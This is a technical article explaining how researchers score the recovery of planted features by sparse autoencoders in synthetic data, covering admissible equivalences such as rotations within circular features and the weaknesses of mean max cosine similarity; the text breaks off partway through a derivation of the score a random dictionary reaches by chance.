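# Scoring the recovery of planted features up to the generator's own equivalences

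## What are planted features, and how is their recovery scored?

A planted feature is a pattern that a researcher writes into artificial data to test whether a pattern-finding method can recover it. The practice belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, particularly language models. A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activation vectors, and does arithmetic on them layer by layer. Much of the field assumes that such a vector is a sum of meaningful parts, called features, perhaps one for legal language and another for the day of the week. In the simplest picture, each feature has a fixed direction in the space of activation vectors and a strength that is zero on most inputs.

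Nobody has the true list of features for a real language model, because training produces only the network's weights. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, call this a key obstacle to improving methods for recovering features, because researchers have to rely on indirect tests, such as whether a short verbal description predicts when a learned unit switches on. These tests can be faulty, and the faults are hard to notice on a real model. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found a faulty test by building a perfect answer from planted directions and their exact strengths. He gave this answer to a popular test that measures how well deleting a few learned units removes an unwanted association from a classifier, and the test ranked it below 11 of 35 ordinary trained ones.

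A result on planted data is established only for that data. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, warn that applying it to a trained network requires checking how the network's own features behave, which nobody knows. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore treat their synthetic data as an easier test. A method that fails when the data really is a sum of feature directions is unlikely to work on a language model, where that structure is only a hypothesis.

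### The generator

The generator is the random process that produces the data. The standard one builds every data vector as a weighted sum:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\, d_i$$

The vectors $d_1, \dots, d_N$ are the planted directions. They usually have length 1 and stay fixed for the whole data set. The coefficients $c_i$ change from sample to sample and give the strength of each feature. They are sparse, meaning that almost all of them are zero in any one sample, and in most versions they are never negative. The list of all the $d_i$ is the planted basis. (In linear algebra a basis has exactly as many vectors as the space has dimensions. Here the word also covers longer lists.)

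*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical version. Its data vectors have 100 entries, and its 3,200 planted directions are drawn at random. In each sample, each feature independently has a probability of 0.00625 of firing, meaning that its coefficient is above zero, so an average of 20 features fire per sample. A second random draw sets the strength.

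A space of 100 dimensions has room for only 100 mutually perpendicular directions, so 3,200 of them have to overlap. Packing in more features than there are dimensions goes by the name of superposition. The usual measure of overlap is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

For $u = (4, 3, 0, 0)$ and $v = (1, 0, 0, 0)$, the dot product is 4 and the lengths are 5 and 1, so the cosine is 0.8 and the angle is about 37 degrees. Doubling $u$ doesn't change the cosine, because the dot product and the length of $u$ both double. Vectors that point in the same direction have cosine 1, perpendicular vectors have cosine 0, and opposite vectors have cosine −1.

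For $N$ unit vectors in $m$ dimensions, the squared cosines over all ordered pairs of distinct vectors add up to at least $N(N-m)/m$, a classical bound that Shi and colleagues review. With 3,200 planted directions in 100 dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine between two directions is therefore at least 0.098. Random directions give 0.1, which is close to this minimum.

Overlap does little harm as long as few features fire together. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with three unit directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that every pair has cosine −0.5. If only the first feature fires, with strength $t$, projecting the data vector onto the three directions gives $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. Setting the negative values to zero then recovers all three features' strengths exactly, even though the data has only two dimensions. If two features fire at strength $t$, their projections are each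 $t/2$ instead of $t$. If all three fire at strength $t$, the vectors cancel and the data vector is zero, just as it is when no feature fires.

### Sparse autoencoders

The method that most of this research puts to the test is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a small neural network that tries to undo the sum above using the data vectors alone; it never gets the planted directions or the coefficients. A basic SAE works in two steps:

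$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_j z_j\, w_j + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each index $j$ labels one latent, the SAE's counterpart of a feature. The number $z_j$ is the latent's activation on this sample, and the vector $w_j$ is its decoder direction, which the SAE multiplies by $z_j$ and adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The decoder directions make up the learned dictionary. Training adjusts the weights to keep $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ small, while a penalty on the activations keeps most of them at zero. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations.

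An SAE can reconstruct data well without recovering the true features, although the hope is that the lowest-loss sparse reconstruction uses them. In a variant of the Korznikov set-up where some features fire far more often than others, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance in the data. Yet in three of the four SAE designs, only 7 to 9% of the planted directions had a latent with cosine similarity of at least 0.8, and almost all of those were among the most frequent features. The fourth design reached 43%. Reconstruction error alone would not have revealed this, so researchers who have the planted basis compare the latents with it directly.

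### Directions and activations

Planted data comes with two kinds of ground truth, the feature directions $d_i$ and the coefficients $c_i$ for each sample. One way to score recovery is to compare the SAE's decoder directions with the planted directions, usually by cosine similarity. Another is to run the SAE on many samples and compare each latent's activations with a planted feature's coefficients, either by correlation or by checking whether the two are active on the same samples.

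These comparisons can disagree, for example when a latent's decoder direction matches a planted feature perfectly but the latent also fires on many samples where that feature is absent. Chanin measured something like this across 35 SAEs trained on synthetic data, with between 15 and 45 latents active per sample. As more latents became active, agreement in direction rose gently or levelled off, but agreement in firing fell steadily in four of the five SAE designs, because extra firing counts as a mistake in that score. Tuning an SAE on one score may therefore lead to a different setting than tuning it on the other.

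The opposite mismatch can be produced with one line of code. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions among the latents of an SAE trained on a real language model, so that every latent fired exactly as before but had a different direction. Scores on tests that use only the activations barely changed. The score on a standard probing test, which classifies text from a few latents, went from 0.858 to 0.857, and the score for describing latents in words stayed at 0.790. The score on a test that edits the model through the decoder directions fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

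### Three features in four dimensions

The argument from here on uses a small example. The data has four dimensions, with perpendicular axes $e_1, e_2, e_3, e_4$, and the generator contains three planted features.

- Feature A lies along $e_1$. Its coefficient $a$ is sparse and never negative.
- Feature B lies along $e_2$. Its coefficient $b$ is also sparse and never negative, and B fires independently of A.
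- Feature C fills the plane of $e_3$ and $e_4$. Whenever C is active, its coefficient is a point on a circle of radius 1, at an angle $\theta$ that is equally likely to take any value. C is independent of A and B.

A sample with C active is then

$$x = a\, e_1 + b\, e_2 + \cos\theta\; e_3 + \sin\theta\; e_4$$

For instance, if $a = 2$, $b = 0$ and $\theta = 30°$, then $x = (2,\, 0,\, 0.87,\, 0.5)$. This example has no superposition, which keeps the arithmetic short.

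Researchers have found features like C in language models. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. It also gives a test for whether a multidimensional feature is really one feature. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. (The exact definition of the second case also requires one part to occupy fewer dimensions.) A round Gaussian cloud is reducible because its two coordinates are independent. The circle is irreducible because, however the axes are rotated, the squares of its two coordinates must add up to 1, which makes them dependent, and both are nonzero except at isolated points. C therefore counts as one two-dimensional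 feature, and it would be a mistake to call it two features, "$e_3$" and "$e_4$".

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of where such circles come from. They observe that how often two months appear together in text depends on the interval between them and hardly at all on which months they are. They prove that simple word-embedding models trained on such statistics give each month a sine and a cosine coordinate of equal amplitude. Because the amplitudes are equal, the months lie on a circle, and no axis in the plane is longer or otherwise more important than the rest.

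Weekdays fit the description less well than a colour wheel would. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B represents the weekdays as seven separate states around a circle, with almost nothing in between. Mentioning a clock time moved a day's representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Seven separate points would mark out seven directions in the plane, whereas feature C, an idealised hue that can take any value, marks out none.

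### A stored basis that the data does not single out

The researcher who writes this generator has to put something in the file. A plane needs two axes, so the file lists $e_1, e_2, e_3, e_4$. For A and B the listing records a fact about the data. Many samples contain A without B, or B without A, and those samples line up along $e_1$ and $e_2$. For C, the choice of $e_3$ and $e_4$ was a convenience. Turn both axes by 45 degrees within their plane:

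$$u = \frac{e_3 + e_4}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{e_4 - e_3}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The contribution of C is now $\cos(\theta - 45°)\, u + \sin(\theta - 45°)\, v$. Since $\theta$ was equally likely to be any angle, so is $\theta - 45°$. A file listing $e_1, e_2, u, v$ would therefore produce data with exactly the same distribution, and no one could tell from any number of samples which file the researcher had used. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) plant circles and other curved shapes in synthetic data. They make the same point about SAEs, noting that two training runs may return different dictionaries for the same shape and both be valid.

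Suppose a method that allows negative coefficients returns $e_1, e_2, u, v$. (A basic SAE doesn't allow them, so it needs more than two latents to cover a full circle.) The answer is correct, but the closest matches to the stored $e_3$ and $e_4$ each have cosine 0.71. The best cosines for the four stored directions average 0.85.

A second method returns $e_3$ and $e_4$ unchanged but mixes A with B, giving $p = (e_1 + e_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $q = (e_1 - e_2)/\sqrt{2}$. This answer is wrong because it now takes both $p$ and $q$ to represent a sample containing only A, and a negative amount of $q$ to represent one containing only B. This dictionary's average is also 0.85, so no threshold on the average can accept the first dictionary and reject the second.

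Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, study errors of this sort in scores that compare learned activations with true coefficients. They built the learned representations by hand instead of training them, to be sure that the errors came from the score. A low score for a correct answer is a false negative, and a high score for a wrong one is a false positive. More samples do not fix errors caused by a mismatch between what the score assumes and how the data is generated. In the running example, a threshold of 0.9 on the average cosine fails the dictionary with $u$ and $v$, which is a false negative. A score that ignores rotation and checks only whether the learned directions span the same space as the stored ones would pass that dictionary, but it would also pass the one that mixed up A and B, which is a false positive.

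## Which changes to a planted basis leave the data unchanged?

In the running example, rotating $e_3$ and $e_4$ by 45 degrees gives a correct answer, but rotating $e_1$ and $e_2$ by the same angle gives a wrong one. The two rotations act on the directions in the same way but affect the coefficients differently, so a definition of a harmless change has to cover directions and coefficients together.

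### Admissible equivalence

The planted directions are the columns of a matrix $D$, and each sample is $x = Dc$, where the coefficients $c$ are drawn from a joint distribution $P$. The generator also has stated assumptions, for example that coefficients are never negative or that A fires independently of B. Two pairs $(D, P)$ and $(D', P')$ are equivalent if they produce the same data distribution and both meet the stated assumptions. An admissible equivalence is a change that turns one pair into an equivalent one. The equivalence class of the planted basis contains every pair that these changes can reach.

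Suppose the number of directions stays the same. Take any invertible matrix $T$ and set

$$c' = Tc, \qquad D' = D\,T^{-1}$$

Then $D'c' = Dc$ on every sample, so the data stay the same whatever $T$ is. We only need to check whether the new directions and coefficients still meet the assumptions.

Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, prove a general version of this that also covers nonlinear generators. They define one set of coefficient transformations that result from applying one allowed generator function and then the inverse of another, and a second set that map one allowed coefficient distribution to another. The transformations that no amount of data can rule out are exactly those in both sets. Adding an assumption can shrink either set but never enlarges their overlap.

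Which changes are admissible depends on the assumptions about the hidden variables. Two classical methods, factor analysis and independent component analysis, both model data as a linear mixture of hidden variables. Factor analysis assumes that these variables are independent standard Gaussians. A cloud of such points is round, so rotating it leaves the distribution unchanged, but doubling one variable gives it the wrong variance. Rotation is therefore admissible and scaling isn't. Independent component analysis assumes only that the variables are independent and non-Gaussian, with no fixed scale. This makes scaling admissible but rules out a general rotation, which would make the variables dependent.

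The theorem requires that different coefficient vectors always give different data vectors. The running example meets this condition because it has four linearly independent directions in four dimensions. A generator with more directions than dimensions meets it only if sparsity prevents two allowed coefficient vectors from giving the same data vector.

Xi and Bloem-Reddy also argue that when several fits of a model are equivalent, a computation on the fitted model makes sense only if it gives the same output for all of them. In the running example, "Add 1 to the third coefficient" does not meet this condition, because it moves the data along $e_3$ in one description and along $u$ in the other. "Delete feature C" meets it, because both descriptions then give $(a, b, 0, 0)$. A recovery score is also a computation on a fitted model, so its value shouldn't depend on which of two equivalent bases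 the researcher saved.

### The three standard classes

Theoretical papers usually phrase their results as identifiability up to a class $\mathcal{G}$ of transformations. In the definition that Joshi and colleagues use, true coefficients $z$ generate the data, and a learned encoder turns the data into learned coefficients $\hat z$. The encoder identifies the true coefficients up to $\mathcal{G}$ if the whole route from $z$ to $\hat z$ amounts to one transformation $h$ in $\mathcal{G}$. They list three standard classes, all of which assume as many learned coefficients as true ones:

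- Permutation and scaling: $h(z) = \Pi \Lambda z$, where $\Pi$ reorders the coefficients and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ multiplies each by its own nonzero number.
- Invertible affine: $h(z) = Mz + m$, where $M$ may mix all the coefficients as long as the mixing is reversible.
- Elementwise nonlinear: each learned coefficient is a smooth invertible function of a single true one, such as its cube.

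None of these classes fits the running example. Permutation and scaling is too strict for C, whose axes may be rotated. The affine class is too lenient for A and B, because it would accept the dictionary that mixes them. The elementwise nonlinear class includes changes that a linear generator can't compensate for. If $a^3$ replaces $a$, no fixed direction multiplied by $a^3$ gives $a\,e_1$ for every $a$.

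The right class treats the parts of the data differently. Among changes that keep four directions, it consists of the matrices

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} M & 0 \\ 0 & Q \end{pmatrix}$$

where $M$ is a $2 \times 2$ matrix with one positive entry in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, and $Q$ is any rotation or reflection of C's plane. The samples in which a single feature is active show why nothing else works. Those with only A lie on the ray along $e_1$, those with only B on the ray along $e_2$, and those with only C on a circle in the plane of $e_3$ and $e_4$. Any other description under the same assumptions has to put its two rays and its circle in exactly those places.

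### Changes that keep the number of directions

Permutation is always admissible. The order of the list carries no information, and the coefficients simply move along with their directions.

Scaling multiplies a direction by a positive number and divides its coefficient by the same number. This is admissible if the assumptions leave magnitudes free, as they do for A and B but not for C, where the generator sets the circle's radius to 1. Some generators exclude scaling for every feature. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) requires planted directions of length 1 and coefficients that are never negative, which leaves only permutation out of these first options. The length requirement is mostly a convention, since anyone can rescale an SAE's decoder vectors to length 1 after training without looking at the planted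 basis.

A sign flip, which replaces $d$ by $-d$ and $c$ by $-c$, is admissible only if coefficients may be negative. Researchers differ on whether to count a flipped feature as recovered. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an SAE identifiable if separate training runs agree up to order and sign. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, which urges researchers to check whether separate runs find the same features, also treat opposite directions as a match. That suits their synthetic data, whose coefficients come from a Gaussian and take both signs. Accepting a flip would be a mistake for feature A, because a latent that points along $-e_1$ and has positive activations can only add negative amounts of A, which the data do not contain.

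Nelson and colleagues point out that ReLU and TopK (which keeps only the $k$ largest activations) usually let only positive activations through, and that trained SAEs often contain pairs of latents with nearly opposite directions. If the generator uses signed coefficients, one planted feature may therefore occupy two latents.

Rotation is admissible only within a subspace where the coefficient distribution is rotationally symmetric. C meets this condition, but the plane of A and B does not, and rotating it to the basis $p, q$ breaks every assumption that the generator makes about A and B. Suppose A and B fire independently, each on 10% of samples, so an average of 0.2 coefficients are active per sample. In the basis $p, q$, both coefficients are nonzero whenever either feature fires, which happens on 19% of samples, so the average rises to 0.38. The coefficient of $q$ is also negative whenever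 $b$ exceeds $a$, and its absolute value never exceeds the coefficient of $p$, so the two coefficients aren't independent.

Permutations, scalings, sign flips and rotations are all invertible square matrices. In the running example the admissible ones form a group, provided that permutations move whole features and don't separate $e_3$ from $e_4$. Doing nothing is admissible, and so is undoing an admissible change or making several in a row. A score can therefore allow for all of them at once by taking the best fit over the group.

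### Merging and splitting

Merging replaces several directions with one. For A and B, this would be admissible only if they always fired together in a fixed ratio. If $b = ra$ on every sample, then $x = a(e_1 + r e_2)$ whenever C is off, so one direction is enough. Even an exact rule such as $b = a^2$ would not allow merging, because the data would then trace a curve, which one direction can't reproduce.

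This is stricter than asking whether merging loses information. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit with a measurable temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Resistance depends on temperature, and voltage is current times resistance, so temperature and current determine the other two. A representation that keeps only temperature and current therefore loses no information. But if each quantity had its own planted direction, an SAE would still need more than two directions to rebuild the data, because the ratios between the quantities vary.

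Splitting gives one planted feature several latents. Since $a\,e_1 = s\,e_1 + (a - s)\,e_1$ for any $s$, two copies of $e_1$ can share A's coefficient in infinitely many ways. One copy might be active for A's weak activations and the other for its strong ones. Each sample would then have as many active latents as before, so a limit on that number does not exclude the split.

Limiting the size of the dictionary rules out splitting one feature into several copies. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, explain that some limit is unavoidable, because a dictionary with one direction for each sample reconstructs the whole data set perfectly with a single active direction at a time. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) deals with an unknown number of features by defining the target as the minimal set, which makes a split inadmissible.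 Requiring all features to fire independently also rules out a split in which two copies take turns, since one copy is always silent when the other fires.

Neither merging nor splitting belongs to a group of the kind described above. Merging turns four coefficients into three, and no matrix can reverse that for every input. The merged direction alone doesn't determine its parts either, because many pairs of vectors add up to $e_1 + e_2$. Splitting turns four coefficients into five, so the same matrix can't be applied twice in a row. The equivalence class is still well defined, because "same data, same assumptions" makes sense for dictionaries of any size, but there is no single group to search.

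### When sparsity makes the planted basis unique

With more directions than dimensions, many coefficient vectors give the same data vector. Most of them have a large number of nonzero entries, however, and a sparse generator never produces those. Call a vector $k$-sparse if at most $k$ of its entries are nonzero. The planted directions satisfy the spark condition if no two different $k$-sparse coefficient vectors give the same data:

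$$Dc = Dc' \;\Longrightarrow\; c = c' \quad \text{for all } k\text{-sparse } c \text{ and } c'$$

When there are at least $2k$ directions, this is the same as requiring every $2k$ of them to be linearly independent. The three directions from the earlier superposition example, 120 degrees apart in a plane, satisfy the condition for $k = 1$ because no two are parallel. They fail for $k = 2$ because $d_1 + d_2 = -d_3$, which gives two ways to write the same data vector. If the generator forbids negative coefficients, the second way is not allowed, so the condition is stricter than such a generator needs.

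Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that under this spark condition, and with enough varied samples, any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs every sample perfectly from $k$-sparse coefficients must match the planted one up to permutation and nonzero scaling. Only the planted dictionary has to satisfy the spark condition, and the coefficients don't have to be independent.

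The proof is short for $k = 1$. If the data contain one sample along each planted direction, a rival dictionary must reproduce each sample from one of its own directions, so every planted direction is a multiple of some rival direction. Two planted directions can't be multiples of the same rival direction, because they would then be parallel, which the spark condition forbids. The two dictionaries have the same number of directions, so their directions match one to one.

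For larger $k$, the samples with the same $k$ active features fill a $k$-dimensional subspace. With enough samples, some $k$ rival directions must span it too. The intersections of these subspaces then isolate single features. For instance, the plane of $d_1$ and $d_2$ meets the plane of $d_1$ and $d_3$ only along $d_1$.

Garfinkle and Hillar show that the data needn't contain every possible combination of active features. If the collection of combinations is suitably regular, it is enough that the combinations containing a given feature have only that feature in common. If the running example's data came from four separate directions, $e_1$ and $e_2$ would meet this requirement, but $e_3$ and $e_4$ would not. Except at isolated points on the circle, $e_3$ and $e_4$ are both active whenever either one is, so intersecting the combinations can identify their plane but not the individual directions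 within it. This agrees with the earlier result that rotations are admissible for C and inadmissible for A and B.

Song and colleagues apply the theorem to SAEs. They argue that a TopK SAE meets the theorem's conditions if it reconstructs the data perfectly and if encoding a decoded vector always returns the original activations. The second property implies the spark condition, because if two different sparse activation vectors decoded to the same data vector, the encoder would have to return both for the same input.

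Song and colleagues tested this on 16 planted directions in 8 dimensions, with 3 features active per sample, which gives 560 possible trios. The original theorem uses 940,800 specially constructed samples for this case, but Hillar and Sommer also prove a version with random strengths that needs four samples per trio, or 2,240. Song and colleagues generated 50,000. After the best one-to-one matching, the TopK SAE's directions had an average absolute cosine of 0.97 with the planted ones, while an SAE that used a sparsity penalty instead reached 0.63. Both had the same data, so ambiguity in the data can't account for the lower figure.

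Uniqueness also doesn't guarantee that training will find the planted directions. In the set-up of Korznikov and colleagues, any 100 of the random planted directions are linearly independent with probability 1, so the spark condition holds up to $k = 50$. Yet most of their SAEs missed the great majority of those directions when firing rates were uneven. The theorem's sample size is too large to be a practical guide at that scale, because it exceeds $10^{104}$ for 3,200 directions and $k = 20$.

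The restriction on dictionary size matters just as much. Garfinkle and Hillar work out what survives if the learned dictionary is too large. Suppose the data contain combinations of active features such that every feature appears in exactly $r$ of them. A learned dictionary with $\bar m$ directions, where the generator has $m$, is then certain to contain at least

$$m - (r-1)(\bar m - m)$$

of the planted ones. With $m = 16$, $\bar m = 18$ and $r = 2$, that is 14. The guarantee requires $\bar m(r-1) < mr$. When several features fire together, $r$ is at least 2, so the guarantee is gone by the time the learned dictionary is twice the size of the planted one. Researchers often train SAEs that are far larger than that.

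### Perfect reconstruction with no feature recovered

Tang and colleagues prove that SAEs and related methods can reach zero reconstruction loss without recovering a single planted feature, which seems to contradict the uniqueness theorem. They assume that features are so sparse that they almost always fire alone. The loss is then zero exactly when the network reconstructs each planted direction correctly by itself. If there are more latents than planted features, many different solutions meet this condition. In their example, none of the four planted directions lines up with a learned one.

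A similar solution is easy to build for the running example. Take four perpendicular directions, each of which mixes all the planted axes equally:

$$h_1 = \tfrac12(1,1,1,1), \quad h_2 = \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1), \quad h_3 = \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1), \quad h_4 = \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1)$$

An SAE can reconstruct every vector exactly with eight latents whose encoder and decoder directions are $h_1, \dots, h_4$ and $-h_1, \dots, -h_4$. For each pair $\pm h_i$, ReLU keeps whichever projection is positive, and the decoder uses it to restore the data's component along $h_i$. But each latent has a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with every planted axis, so no latent represents A, B or an axis of C.

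This SAE violates the sparsity limit. When only A is active, at strength 2, the SAE needs four latents at strength 1 each, while the planted basis needs one. The uniqueness theorem excludes this solution because it limits both the number of active latents per sample and the size of the dictionary. Tang and colleagues analyse a different problem, in which the loss contains only the reconstruction error, so both results are correct.

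The planted features are still among the good solutions, although reconstruction error alone doesn't distinguish them from the others. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that, for SAEs whose encoder and decoder share one weight matrix, the planted features are an optimal solution up to reordering and unused latents. The proof requires extremely sparse features, enough latents, and planted directions with no positive overlaps.

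Experiments by Tang and colleagues suggest that a tight sparsity limit greatly improves recovery in practice. They planted 1,000 directions in 768 dimensions, with about 10 active per sample, and trained SAEs with 16,000 latents. They counted a planted direction as recovered if some latent's encoder direction had a similarity above 0.95 with it. TopK SAEs recovered 86.7% of the directions with 128 active latents, 93.9% with 64, and all of them with 32. A plain ReLU SAE recovered none in the same setting. The TopK SAEs succeeded even though the learned dictionary was 16 times the size of the planted one, which is far outside the range of Garfinkle and Hillar's guarantee.

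### Five learned dictionaries

The table shows how five possible answers to the running example describe the sample $x = (2, 0, 0.87, 0.5)$, in which A has strength 2, B is off and C is at 30 degrees. Together, the answers cover all the changes discussed so far except a sign flip of A or B.

| Learned dictionary | Directions | Coefficients for $x$ | Admissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted and rescaled | $3e_2,\; e_1/2,\; e_4,\; e_3$ | 0, 4, 0.5, 0.87 | Yes |
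| Plane-rotated | $e_1,\; e_2,\; u,\; v$ | 2, 0, 0.97, −0.26 | Yes |
| Line-mixed | $p,\; q,\; e_3,\; e_4$ | 1.41, 1.41, 0.87, 0.5 | No |
| Split | $e_1,\; e_1,\; e_2,\; e_3,\; e_4$ | $s$, $2-s$, 0, 0.87, 0.5 | Depends on the assumptions |
| Merged | $(e_1+e_2)/\sqrt2,\; e_3,\; e_4$ | 1.41, 0.87, 0.5 (inexact) | No |

In the permuted and rescaled dictionary, exchanging $e_3$ and $e_4$ reflects C's plane, which maps the circle onto itself. The plane-rotated dictionary gives $v$ a negative coefficient, which is allowed because the coordinates of C take both signs.

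The line-mixed dictionary at least reconstructs the sample exactly, but the merged one can't. Its closest reconstruction is $(1, 1, 0.87, 0.5)$, which contains equal amounts of A and B.

How to judge the split dictionary depends on whether the generator's assumptions require the smallest possible set of directions. The directions alone don't determine the activations $s$, so two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents. Nelson and colleagues prove that some dictionaries have this ambiguity whatever encoder one starts from, so two training runs may learn the same directions but differ in which latents are active.

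Joshi and colleagues extend their definition of identifiability to cases like this, with more latents than features. The extended definition requires only that some selection of latents, one per recovered feature, match the true coefficients up to the allowed class. If one copy of $e_1$ carries all of $a$ and the other is never active, the split dictionary recovers A up to scaling. If each copy is active on only some of the inputs that contain A, neither copy's coefficients are a rescaled version of $a$, and A does not count as recovered even though its exact direction appears in the dictionary twice.

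## What does mean max cosine similarity count as recovery?

Mean max cosine similarity, or MMCS, is one of the simplest ways to compare a learned dictionary with the planted directions. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge introduced it in a 2022 interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. For each planted direction $d_i$, find the latent whose decoder direction $w_j$ has the highest cosine with it, then average these best cosines over all $N$ planted directions:

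$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j}\, \cos(d_i, w_j)$$

### Two averages and a threshold

A researcher can also find the closest planted direction for each latent and average over the latents. Later papers credit the 2022 report with both versions. Korznikov and colleagues average over the planted directions, while *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) gives a formula that averages over the learned dictionary. *Group-SAE* (2024), which uses MMCS to compare pairs of learned dictionaries, warns that the interpretation of the result depends on the direction of the comparison.

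The average over planted directions falls when the dictionary omits a planted feature. In the running example, a dictionary with only $e_1, e_3, e_4$ leaves out feature B, so the best cosine for $e_2$ is 0 and the average is 0.75. The average over latents is still 1, because every latent matches a planted direction.

The average over latents detects spurious latents. Adding the direction $\tfrac12(1,1,1,1)$ to a perfect copy of the stored basis lowers this average from 1 to 0.9. The average over planted directions stays at 1, and adding latents can never lower it, because each maximum then covers a larger set.

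A third version reports the share of planted features whose best cosine reaches a threshold such as 0.8 or 0.9. This share can differ between cases that have the same average. For example, the average is 0.7 if every feature has a best cosine of 0.7, and also if half have 1 and half have 0.4. With a threshold of 0.9, the share is zero in the first case and 50% in the second.

The choice of threshold can greatly change how many features count as recovered. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained SAEs on 256 planted features in 64 dimensions. In the best setting with 256 latents, the median best cosine was 0.73. On average, 23 features had a latent with cosine at least 0.90, but only about one had a latent above 0.95.

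### Scores for the five dictionaries

The table applies all three versions to the five dictionaries from the running example, using $e_1, e_2, e_3, e_4$ as the stored basis.

| Learned dictionary | Admissible? | Average over planted directions | Average over latents | Planted directions with cosine ≥ 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted and rescaled | Yes | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Plane-rotated | Yes | 0.854 | 0.854 | 50% |
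| Line-mixed | No | 0.854 | 0.854 | 50% |
| Split | Depends on the assumptions | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Merged | No | 0.854 | 0.902 | 50% |

The merged, plane-rotated and line-mixed dictionaries all score 0.854, although only the plane-rotated one is correct. Changing the threshold for individual features doesn't help, since all five dictionaries get 100% at 0.7. The average over latents is even higher for the merged dictionary than for the plane-rotated one.

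MMCS handles the permuted and rescaled dictionary correctly because a cosine doesn't depend on length and a maximum doesn't depend on order. But MMCS does depend on rotation, and rotating C's axes by 180 degrees lowers the score more than rotating them by 45. The dictionary then contains $-e_3$ and $-e_4$, which is still an admissible description of the circle, but the best cosines for $e_3$ and $e_4$ are 0 and the average over planted directions falls to 0.5. Four independent random directions in four dimensions would average about 0.52, so a correct dictionary can score slightly worse than a random one.

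Taking absolute values of the cosines would fix this case, since every rotation of C's axes would then score between 0.854 and 1. But a latent along $-e_1$ would also count as a perfect match for feature A, whose coefficient is never negative.

The split dictionary gets a perfect score on all three versions, although two of its latents are copies of each other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure such duplication with a separate score called uniqueness. They find the best-matching planted feature for each latent and divide the number of distinct matches by the number of latents. The split dictionary has four distinct matches for five latents, so its uniqueness is 0.8. Uniqueness doesn't detect merging, though. The merged dictionary's three latents have three different best matches, so its uniqueness is 1.

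### One latent as the match for several features

When MMCS averages over planted directions, one latent can be the best match for any number of them. In the merged dictionary, $(e_1 + e_2)/\sqrt2$ is the best match for both $e_1$ and $e_2$. The merged dictionary scores 0.854 and the dictionary that leaves out B scores 0.75, even though the merged dictionary represents neither A nor B and the other represents A correctly.

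The same thing happens with larger mixtures. A latent that mixes $k$ perpendicular directions equally has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with each, so it adds $\sqrt{k}$ to the sum of best cosines. A latent that matches one of them exactly adds only 1.

This matters most when the SAE has far fewer latents than the generator has features. The benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso plants 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and recommends SAEs with 4,096 latents. If every latent matched a different planted feature exactly, the other 12,288 features would have only accidental matches, and the average over planted directions would be about 0.35. If each latent instead mixed four features equally, with no feature used twice, that average would be about 0.5. The average over latents ranks the exact matches higher, at 1 compared with about 0.5 for the mixtures, so it is the safer choice for narrow SAEs.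 The problem can arise in practice because the reconstruction loss encourages SAEs of this size to learn mixtures.

A threshold limits this sharing only if it is high enough. A latent halfway between two planted directions with cosine $\rho$ has the cosine

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

with each of them. It therefore reaches 0.8 with both when $\rho$ is at least 0.28, and 0.9 with both when $\rho$ is at least 0.62. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, most have a neighbour with cosine above 0.28, but there is almost certainly no pair with cosine 0.62. One-to-one matching, which gives each planted feature its own latent, prevents sharing at any threshold.

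### The chance level

A score of 0.4 sounds like partial recovery, but a random dictionary may reach almost that much. Take a fixed unit vector and a random unit vector in $n$ dimensions. The probability that their cosine is at least $\tau$ is at most $e^{-n\tau^2/2}$, a standard bound that Korznikov and colleagues use to show that SAEs held close to random starting directions are very unlikely to contain a given feature. With $m$ random directions, the probability that at least one reaches $\tau$ is at most $m$ times as large:

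$$P(\text{largest cosine} \ge \tau) \;\le\; m\, e^{-n\tau^2/2}$$

The right-hand side equals 1 at

$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{n}}$$

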